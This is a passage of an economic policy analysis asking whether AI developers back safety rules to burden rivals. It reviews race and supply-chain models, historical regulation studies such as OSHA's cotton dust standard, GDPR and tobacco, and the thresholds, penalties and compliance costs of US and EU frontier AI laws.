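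When the firms slow down without a regulator, the burden falls on the leader. The follower always races until it has caught up, partly because the leader is less willing to wait for a slower rival. The leader slows or stops to let it catch up, but only if the lead is small enough and capability is not too far above the safety threshold. Far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing and accepts the chance of disaster, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth while existing models remained risky.

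One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples sets α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and the discount rate at 3. The hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and the leader starts 0.1 ahead, exactly on the threshold. The table shows the value of each course to each firm, per unit of that firm's current profit. The leader's first two figures are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the others follow from their profit formula. Their model has no regulator, so the last row adds one that holds both firms to the speed of safety from the start.

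| Course of development | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows until level, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Leader slows until level, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| A speed limit binds both from the start | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The leader won't slow down if it expects the follower to keep racing afterwards, because its payoff would be 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing. It will slow down if it expects the follower to slow down too once they are level, even though it loses its lead. If its lead were 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would rather race forever than slow down immediately, even if it expected the follower to slow down later. The speed limit is the best of the four options for the leader because it removes the danger and preserves the lead.

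The follower also gains 16 percent from the speed limit, the same as the leader. In this model, profits grow at a rate set by the two firms' speeds, not by who is ahead, so the value of a common limit doesn't depend on rank. Leaders and followers should therefore both support a uniform limit when the hazard is high and oppose it when the hazard is low. They should disagree about a slowdown by the leader alone, which the follower likes best. They might also disagree about a uniform limit if being first carried some permanent advantage, such as customers who never switch.

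Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release. A firm that races in secret gains a lead before its rival finds out and responds, so in the middle range of hazard, pacing survives only if that delay is short. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator placed inside the company, which is the first step Amodei proposed. Even with a short delay, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium. A law could move them from that equilibrium to the pacing one, which both prefer.

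All of this assumes that a disaster ends both firms' profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same assumption in a legal argument for compulsory insurance. It argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but that each developer spends too little on care because its competitors would bear most of the loss. An insurer that covered them all could police them, and might raise both their profits and public welfare by preventing an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The assumption is less likely to hold for smaller accidents. If customers moved from the company responsible to its competitors, those competitors would have much less reason to pay for its safety.

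### Developers and the firms that build on them

Many companies adapt another company's general model for a particular use, such as medical screening or customer service. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one general developer and one such specialist. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both. The two companies bargain over how to share revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist then adds to it. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product.

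In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, each company's cost is the square of its contribution to safety, and the two companies share revenue equally. The model gives these results under three regimes.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
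| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second rule backfires, even though its standard is slightly below the level the two companies had reached without it. Because the law will make the specialist reach 0.49 anyway, the developer stops spending on safety. The specialist then does all the safety work and keeps almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak standard on the specialist alone has this effect for any division of revenue that leaves both companies a share.

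The third rule raises safety and both companies' profits. They could not have reached this result through a promise. If the developer invested 0.5 and trusted the specialist to bring the product to 1, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.313 and the developer only 0.125, less than if the developer had never tried. The rule works as a commitment device, binding each company so that the other can rely on it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

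The model is a good explanation of how a company could want a rule that binds it without wanting to hurt anyone. Its weakness is that the two companies already have a contract dividing revenue, so they might be able to add safety levels to it and not need a law. The argument works only where a regulator can check safety better than a court enforcing a contract could. The model also has no rival developers, so a rule cannot help the developer by hurting them.

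*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) changes the model by having several specialists compete. The provider of the general model invests in safety first, then bargains with each specialist over a fee. The specialists make their own safety investments and then compete for customers. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees don't fully repay it for the benefits its investment brings to all the specialists.

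In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the specialists never lowers safety, though a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model, in which weak standards can backfire, to that model's simplified costs and lack of direct competition among specialists. The backfiring effect is therefore a less reliable guide to policy than it would seem from the proof alone. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic output or bad legal advice, excludes catastrophic risk, and treats the specialists as identical.

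In Tsoy's model, a moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's total profit, but it lowers the provider's own profit because the provider had already chosen its most profitable level of spending. Its customers therefore have reason to ask for the rule. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the developer has reason to ask for a standard that covers both itself and its customers.

### Rules about openness

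Openness affects competition because disclosures that make a model easier to adapt may also help customers switch to another one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an incumbent developer, a customer that builds an application on its model, and an entrant that offers a competing model in a second period. The incumbent first sets its fee and decides how much to disclose. The customer then adapts the model and gains experience with it. In the second period, the customer either stays and uses that experience or switches to the entrant and uses what the incumbent disclosed.

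The customer stays only if its experience is worth at least as much as the public information. In one example from Xu and colleagues, full openness is 0.55, and the incumbent can charge its high fee and still keep the customer only if it limits openness to about 0.32. By their formulas, it then earns about 36 over the two periods, compared with about 25 if it opened fully and let the customer go. Under a law that required full openness, the incumbent would lose the difference and the entrant would win the customer. Xu and colleagues show that such a law can also reduce welfare. An incumbent that had charged a low fee to build up the customer's experience would no longer have a reason to do so, and the higher fee can discourage more adaptation than the openness encourages.

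Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine laws that spare open models some of their duties. The regulator sets the degree of openness that qualifies, θ, and a penalty p for models that fall short. The developer chooses how open to be, and a specialist then improves the model. The developer stays closed if

p < θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

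where α₀ is the model's quality before the specialist's work and α₁ its quality afterwards. The developer's share of revenue is δ, its gain in reputation from openness is ε, and c is the cost of running the model. For a strong model the right side is large, so the developer pays the penalty and keeps its model closed. For a weak one, a modest penalty can push the developer to open the model, and both companies may gain from the specialist's improvements. Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between developers, and they treat openness as generally beneficial, although they say that a regulator must also consider the safety risks of more capable models.

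### Predicted stances and the missing data

Applied to the positions companies might take on a bill, the models give these predictions.

| Rule | Should support it | Should oppose it | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit on both firms, high hazard | Leader and follower | Neither | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Speed limit on both firms, low hazard | Neither | Leader and follower | Fudenberg and Koh |
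| Well-chosen safety standards for developer and specialist | Both | Neither | Laufer and colleagues |
| Weak standard for specialists only | Developer | Specialists | Laufer and colleagues |
| Moderate standard for the provider only | Specialists | Provider | Tsoy |
| Compulsory openness | Entrant | Incumbent trying to keep its customers | Xu and colleagues |
| Penalty with an exemption for open models | Some developers of weak models | Developers of strong models | Qiu and colleagues |

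No row has leaders supporting a uniform safety rule and followers opposing it. The models that divide developers by strength or time of entry do so over openness, and there the leader is on the side of less regulation. The general theory of rivals' costs and the timing example with a follower that copies still support the leader-laggard pattern, but a company that fits the pattern does not confirm any of these AI models.

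None of the models has been tested against companies' positions on safety rules. Qiu and colleagues come closest by comparing their results with actual releases, in which better models tend to have more closed components, but a release is a product decision and weak evidence of a company's view of a bill. Xu and colleagues warn that public data on prices, disclosure and customer loyalty could not show which strategy an incumbent was following, since better models or better marketing would produce similar patterns. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses data from a race game in which players choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and compares people's choices with those of AI models, but the players don't vote on the rules.

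In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same leader supports a speed limit at one level of hazard and opposes it at another. Testing the model against companies' positions on safety rules would therefore require each company's own estimate of the hazard. Companies seldom publish a numerical estimate, and one that wanted a rule for commercial reasons would have a motive to overstate the hazard.

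## What happened when other industries were regulated

AI safety laws are too new for economists to have measured their effects on the firms they cover, but there are decades of data on older rules in other industries. Such data can test both parts of the rival-cost explanation, which are that some firms gain from a rule because it costs their competitors more, and that those firms ask for the rule. Most of the measurements cover only the gains, which don't show that a firm asked for the rule, because a firm can gain from a rule it fought.

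### Cotton dust and share prices

Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on dust in textile mills. Mills had four years to install better ventilation and, in many cases, new machinery. The industry's trade association took the agency to the Supreme Court and lost in June 1981.

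A rule that raises a firm's expected profits should raise its share price when investors learn of it. An event study estimates the effect of such news by working out how a share would have moved with the rest of the market and treating the remainder, the abnormal return, as the response. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied the method to the cotton dust standard. They followed the monthly returns of fourteen textile firms through 1980, the year the standard took effect, and found positive abnormal returns for makers of both cotton and synthetic textiles. They also found that the shares of copper, lead and zinc smelters rose around a 1973 Supreme Court ruling that required regulators to stop air quality from worsening in regions cleaner than the national standard. The ruling protected existing smelters by making it harder to build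 new ones in those regions.

Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, re-examined the cotton case using daily stock prices and seventeen events from the standard's history. No single event moved textile shares more than ordinary fluctuation could explain. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose or, at best, break even. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, but the range ran from an insignificant loss to OSHA's original estimate of the damage. Hughes and colleagues did not find the advantage for larger cotton firms that Maloney and McCormick had reported.

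The length of the window probably explains much of the disagreement. A year of monthly returns also reflects other events that affected textiles in 1980, and a gain for both synthetic producers and cotton mills is consistent with general good news for the industry. Daily prices around chosen dates exclude most of those events, but they miss whatever investors had already anticipated, and by 1981 the dispute over cotton dust was about ten years old. McWilliams and Siegel, in *Event Studies in Management Research*, tried to replicate three published event studies and warned that careless design can lead researchers to credit an event with an effect it never had. Fourteen firms over one year is weak evidence about who gains from regulation. The later estimate deserves more trust on the direction of the effect, though hardly on the figure of 23 percent.

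Investors may also have been wrong about the cost. According to *Cotton dust regulation*, the standard improved workers' health at a cost far below the original forecasts, although still far above any reasonable value of the benefits. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, therefore used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 instead of share prices. They measured how much revenue textile and clothing firms earned from their assets, equity and costs, allowing for import competition. The firms that survived became more efficient after 1981, and large firms did better than small ones. The number of large textile firms in their database fell by 24 percent, and the number of small ones by 43 percent.

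Those results are only weak evidence that regulation favours strong firms. Feroz and colleagues concede that their yearly figures are too closely related for the usual significance tests. More than half of the surviving textile firms' efficiency score for 1981–91 comes from 1991 alone, ten years after the court ruling. In clothing, large and small firms disappeared at about the same rate, 48 and 46 percent. The study also has no comparison group of unregulated firms, and small textile firms were already closing before the standard took effect.

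Even if the larger mills expected to gain from the cotton dust standard, they let their trade association argue the opposite in court. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard*, part of an advocacy effort to collect industry warnings about regulation, quotes a statement that likened the fight to "the unending war of a free people". The same page acknowledges that the rule closed some older plants but argues that foreign competition would probably have closed them anyway. The standard may therefore have helped some mills and hurt others, but there is no sign that any mills that gained had asked for it.

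### Wages, profits and the size of plants

In *Predation through Regulation* (a 1985 working paper, published as an article in 1987), Bartel and Thomas studied the whole of American manufacturing and argued that a rule can favour some firms in two ways. It may cost one firm more per unit of output than another even if inspectors treat both alike, or inspectors may enforce it more strictly against one kind of firm. OSHA inspected small and non-union firms more intensively per worker, although the difference by size had nearly vanished by 1978. Environmental law set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, which burdened the South and West, where industry was growing.

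Their data cover industries, such as a branch of metalworking, from 1974 to 1978. They measured the burden of regulation by OSHA penalties and spending on pollution control. They estimated how its effect on wages and return on assets varied with the average size of an industry's plants, the share of its workers in unions, and the share in the Northeast and Midwest (the "Frostbelt"). Wages matter because unionised workers may get part of any gain their employer makes from regulation.

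The table gives the estimated effect of more regulation when one characteristic varies and the other two stay at their average. A minus sign means regulation lowered wages or profits. The wage and profit figures use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a pair of rows or columns for the same outcome.

| Outcome and characteristic | At zero | At the average | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
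| Wages, by plant size | −1.78 | 2.04 | 5.57 |
| Wages, by union share | −2.03 | 2.04 | 6.22 |
| Wages, by Frostbelt share | −4.51 | 2.04 | 9.88 |
| Profits, by plant size | −0.146 | −0.033 | −0.056 |
| Profits, by union share | −0.193 | −0.033 | 0.131 |
| Profits, by Frostbelt share | −0.128 | −0.033 | 0.078 |

Bartel and Thomas concluded that regulation shifted wealth from small, non-union firms in the Sunbelt to large, unionised firms in the Frostbelt. Their wage figures fit that conclusion, since moving from the lowest to the highest Frostbelt share raised wages by 5.4 percent at the average level of penalties. Their profit figures fit it less well. Regulation reduced profits in the average industry, and only heavy unionisation or a strong concentration in the Frostbelt reversed the loss. Plant size alone did not reverse it, even at its maximum.

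Bartel and Thomas attributed this to poor profit data and to workers taking most of the gains, and they preferred the wage results. But those results concern employees, while the rival-cost explanation is about the incentives of owners and managers. The data are also industry averages, so any transfer from one firm to another within an industry has to be inferred.

Pollution rules give the clearest evidence on size. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (Pashigian, 1983) compared the twenty manufacturing industries that spent the most on pollution control, relative to the value they added, with the twenty that spent the least and with a sample of 220. Copper smelting spent the most, at 8.7 percent of value added. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the water law of 1972 came into force just before the years the paper covered.

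Between 1972 and 1977, the number of plants in the high-cost industries fell by 5.9 percent, while value added per plant rose by 106 percent, about twice the rise in the wider sample. Between 1963 and 1967, before the laws, the number of plants in these industries had risen, and the plants had grown more slowly than those elsewhere. Small plants' share of these markets rose from 25 percent in 1958 to 30 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977. After allowing for energy prices, market growth and workplace rules, Pashigian estimated that their 1977 share would have been about 32 percent without environmental regulation.

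This evidence is stronger than the cotton studies because it includes a comparison with an earlier period, but it covers market share rather than profit. Pashigian said he couldn't tell whether the surviving large plants earned a higher return, or whether their owners had foreseen the effect. He could say only that the owners of small plants had not benefited.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act suggest that the owners of large plants sometimes gain from regulation. In the American cement industry, the amendments raised the cost of building a new plant, so fewer competitors entered the market. Existing plants' owners would appear to have lost if only their compliance costs were counted, but after accounting for the reduced entry, they gained and their customers lost. *Is environmental regulation bad for competition?*, a survey of this research, likewise concluded that environmental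 rules can favour large firms, deter entry and give established firms a way to keep others out.

### Privacy rules and technology firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is closer to AI regulation in its subject and in how fast the industry changes. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of suppliers for European visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google's and Facebook's shares grew.

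By the end of 2018 both changes had faded in the market as a whole, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A count of suppliers also doesn't measure revenue, so it cannot establish that Google earned more because of the law.

The effect on small software makers looked larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used records of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of the market implied that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. Because the law affected so much of the store at once, the estimate relies on comparing the periods before and after, and could include the effects of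 anything else that reduced the number of apps in 2018.

The app study is the more alarming of the two for a developer that fears compliance costs, because the losers include firms that were never founded. Salop and colleagues argued that firms that do not yet exist are the least able to lobby.

### Firms that supported their own regulation

There is less evidence on which firms ask for rules. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) argues that some firms support climate regulation that will cost them money because it will cost their rivals more. These firms may differ from firms that oppose the regulation in other ways, such as what their customers want or how much their managers worry about the climate.

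Firms that lobby are sometimes behind their competitors. *Rent seeking innovation and protectionism and the American steel industry* compares US steelmakers that lobbied Congress for protection against imports with those that did not. The lobbyists were larger and older but less profitable, and the protection seemed to reward less innovative firms. Trade barriers differ from safety standards because they burden only foreign rivals. Even so, the study suggests that size is not a reliable sign of leadership. A large company that is falling behind may have more reason to ask the state for help than one that is winning.

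Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco, while its smaller rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. The law restricted advertising and required approval for new products. Both measures would tend to protect whichever brand was already the best known, so the companies' positions fit the pattern of leaders supporting regulation and laggards opposing it.

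*Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) uses internal documents from the earlier years of the company's campaign to describe aims other than raising rivals' costs. Philip Morris wanted to repair a public image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale, and it hoped regulation would improve its position in lawsuits. Executives may also have understood the competitive benefit, but the company had enough self-interested reasons to seek regulation without it.

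DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), resisted controls for about a decade on these gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer. In 1986 it began to support international limits, a year before governments agreed to them in the Montreal Protocol, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argued that DuPont expected its research strength to give it an advantage in the more profitable substitutes that a ban would require.

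The science changed in the same years, however. Researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and the 1988 announcement came just after a scientific panel had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. A company persuaded by the evidence alone might have changed its position at the same times. DuPont also led the market both before and after it changed its position, so the rival-cost explanation works only if DuPont's costs shifted relative to its competitors', for example because the prospects for its substitutes improved.

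### What carries over to AI

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that AI companies under heavy competition will use safety rules to burden smaller firms. It offers no measurements of its own, but studies of pollution control and privacy law make one part of this argument plausible, since small firms lost ground under both. Rules that are stricter for newcomers have protected existing plants, and an AI law that tested only new models would resemble them. How inspectors choose their targets may matter as much as the wording of the law, as it did under OSHA.

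But these advantages took time to build up. The textile mills had four years to comply with the dust standard, and the plants Pashigian studied changed over five years. A leading AI developer is rarely more than a few months ahead, so a company that seeks a rule to hold back its rivals is betting that it will still be ahead when the rule takes effect. R Street Institute reports that the lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. It sees this as a reason for incumbents to want protection, but the turnover also makes the value of that protection uncertain, since the next leader would benefit instead. The privacy law is the closest match for the pace of AI, and much of the increase in concentration in that case was gone within seven months.

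Incumbents also gain less from regulation when competitors can easily copy what it restricts. The owner of a smelter gains when regulators make new smelters hard to build, because a competitor cannot get one any other way. An AI company's competitor can download an open-weight model, and a law on future releases would not remove copies already in circulation. Imports had a similar effect in textiles. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that American mills could not pass on the cost of the OSHA standard because foreign mills, which did not have to meet it, would sell more if American prices rose. A leading American developer that has to compete with downloaded models from abroad would face the same difficulty. It would gain from a domestic safety rule mainly in markets where customers cannot or will not use those models, such as government work.

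AI's danger differs in whom it threatens, which weakens the comparison. Cotton dust injured mill workers and smelter smoke injured the neighbours, but the owners lost money only if a court or an agency made them pay. An AI disaster could destroy the developer's own business and its competitors' too, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Unlike a cotton mill, a developer that believes this has a reason to support a rule even if the rule costs its rivals no more than it costs the developer. Its support would look to outsiders just like Philip Morris's.

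Share prices may eventually help to separate the two. If a company that earned nearly all its money from AI models were publicly traded, an event study could compare its share price before and after an unexpected vote on a safety bill. A rise would suggest that investors expected the company to profit from the rule, but it would not show whether they expected a gain at rivals' expense or were relieved that a disaster had become less likely. The share prices of Google and Microsoft would be much harder to interpret because AI models are only part of what those companies sell.

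## Which developers the laws bind, and what compliance costs

A safety rule raises a rival's costs only if the rival has to obey it or depends on a company that does. American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, put their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a very large model and earn substantial revenue. The usual training threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's main threshold is based on computation alone and is ten times lower.

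| Law or bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report on each new model, incident reports; for the larger firms, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million, as amended | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
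| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual independent audit of compliance | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Training above 10²⁶ operations; "large" and "very large" tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports; then framework and yearly audit; then continuous outside assessment | Bill; most duties begin a year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Frontier developers | Federal duties plus any more protective state law | Outline only |
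| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a summary of training data; for the larger models, risk evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025 |

Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists the starting dates of the state laws in an article. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's preemption clause. Trahan's outline of 19 November changed that clause to set a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the revised text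 by the end of the month.

The July bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the tier below. Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases a new one, and must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also follow a published safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and every three months send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

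For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Such a developer must retain a licensed outside body to report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The yearly audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, whereas the outside body also judges whether the framework is good enough. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies would face the outside body's review.

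### Penalties

California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, and only developers above the revenue threshold can incur it. New York allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Some accounts of the New York law give figures ten times higher because they cite the version the legislature passed before the governor negotiated the penalties down.

The FRONTIER Act also sets a maximum of $1 million, but it counts each day as a separate violation and applies the penalty to every frontier developer, including those with no revenue. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a new power to order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act's largest penalties are for defying such an order. A company could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who defied the order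 wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on the August estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue, $65 billion, 3 percent would be nearly $2 billion, while California's $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue. The European ceiling is proportionally highest for small firms, since €15 million is more than 3 percent of turnover for any company below €500 million. A fixed American penalty also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, but the American laws do not cover most small companies.

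### Start-ups and the revenue line

The American thresholds contradict the simple version of a common criticism, that safety rules would shut start-ups out of the market. The forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft released in June, used the same $500 million threshold as the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms the draft would have covered. The list includes leaders and well-funded companies behind them, but no young firm with little revenue. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the July bill, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covered a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem".

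Franklin's description is accurate for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but less so for those that train their own frontier models. A revenue test alone would have let a rich laboratory with nothing to sell train the largest models without any duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion and had almost no public presence. The July bill partly closes the gap. Such a laboratory would have to provide model reports and incident reports as soon as it crossed the computation threshold, but the framework and audit requirements would not apply until its revenue passed $50 million over three years.

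An entrant that had raised a great deal of money could therefore reach the middle tier with revenue of only about $17 million a year. It would have spent at least $1 billion on AI by then, so it would not be a small firm, but it would have little revenue over which to spread a fixed cost. The revenue and spending of affiliated companies also count, so a model developer inside a large corporate group may reach a higher tier than an independent competitor with an equally good model.

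The European rules apply to smaller developers too. Every provider of a general-purpose model must provide documentation, with some exemptions for open models, and low revenue does not exempt a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A leading firm that wanted to burden new entrants would gain more from the European approach than from the American one.

The preemption clause in the July version of the federal bill would stop states from imposing new duties on any AI developer for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. A company too small for the federal duties would therefore avoid state versions of them too. Under the November outline, a state could still bind that company if its law protected the public better than the federal one did.

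This weakens the explanation that leading firms support these particular laws to raise their rivals' costs. The laws come close to the earlier case of a rule that burdens only the leader and helps its rivals. A leader could still gain an advantage over the few competitors above the highest threshold if the same duties cost them much more.

### How large the burden is

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in November 2025 that the federal government would save $600 billion through 2035 if Congress displaced state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The CCIA is a trade group for technology companies that campaigns for such preemption. About $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI.

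The figure covers state AI laws in general, of which Wagener counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Frontier safety laws are a small part of that total, so the figure does not measure what any developer would pay for an audit. It also rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are all correct, the figure does not show how the cost divides between a leader and a follower.

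Before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission paid for a study that produced a lower estimate. The 2021 study, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate because it wanted the law to pass. The study covered high-risk applications, such as software for screening job applicants, and an audit of a frontier developer should cost much more. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors must have access to all the staff, records and systems they reasonably need.

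Suppose a frontier developer's whole compliance programme costs $10 million a year, about thirty times the top of the European range. The table compares that cost with revenue at each threshold, with the federal three-year totals converted to yearly averages.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of revenue taken by $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier | $17 million | 60% |
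| At the California and New York revenue line | $500 million | 2% |
| At the bottom of the "very large" tier | $1.7 billion | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $65 billion | 0.015% |

The cost in the first row is very large relative to revenue, but that company must also be spending an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development, and $10 million is 3 percent of that. Its investors are already funding the rest of its spending. A company with $500 million in revenue would find the cost unwelcome but bearable. If the programme cost $100 million, it would take a fifth of that company's revenue but only 0.15 percent of Anthropic's. The case for a large competitive effect therefore depends on compliance costing far more than the European estimate suggests.

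A cost of $10 million a year is unlikely to drive out a company that has already spent $1 billion on AI. That cost might discourage an investor from backing a new laboratory, but the computation needed to reach the frontier is a much larger obstacle.

Delay could harm a developer more than paperwork. The FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period before release, and a company may publish its report on a new model the same day it releases the model. The outside assessments run on their own schedule. Only an emergency order would hold a model back, for up to 45 days provisionally and another 90 days under a final order, which the Secretary can renew on a new finding. Because an order applies to a named developer, even a provisional one could use up most of a lead as short as OpenAI's over Anthropic in September.

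The most capable companies are also the most likely to face action from the Secretary. An outside body that finds that a "very large" developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers have no such monitor, though the Secretary can act against them too. A leading company that supports the bill therefore accepts a risk that its smaller competitors mostly avoid.

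### What exempt firms could still lose

A company outside the thresholds might still suffer later or indirectly. One worry is that a legislature or regulator will lower the thresholds once the regulatory system exists. The July text allows the official in charge to raise them but not to lower them. In a list of draft comments for the sponsors, the Canary Institute's post proposes the reverse for the computation threshold. Congress could also amend the law, and under the November outline a state could set a lower threshold of its own. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and so reach the computation threshold without any change in the law.

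Other proposals in Congress differ widely in which developers they would cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the prior year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that every AI company, including those worth less than $1 billion, hold a public charter. Her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It would burden start-ups far more than any law in the table, but so far it shows only that some legislators want much wider coverage.

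Companies that adapt other firms' models have a more immediate reason to worry, because the FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether it covers them. The bill counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On one reading, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would become a frontier developer, which would have to file reports and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the bill's definition of a developer refers to the entity that trained the model with that much computation, which favours the narrower reading that excludes the start-up. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

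Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an emergency order also covers versions of the model that anyone has made by altering its weights, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If a start-up had independently modified a downloaded copy, the order might cover its model without clearly binding the start-up.

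Firms exempt from the safety laws could still face liability under two proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act. Both would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An operator may be a small business running a leading developer's model. One lawsuit could cost such a business more than years of audits would cost Anthropic, though insurance or a contract with the developer might cover part of it.

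Start-ups also depend on access to the leaders' models. An emergency order can restrict certain categories of users or channels of access, so it could cut off business customers while still letting the developer use the model internally. A start-up whose product ran on that model would lose access as soon as the order took effect. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, which suggests that customers will take on some compliance work even without an order.

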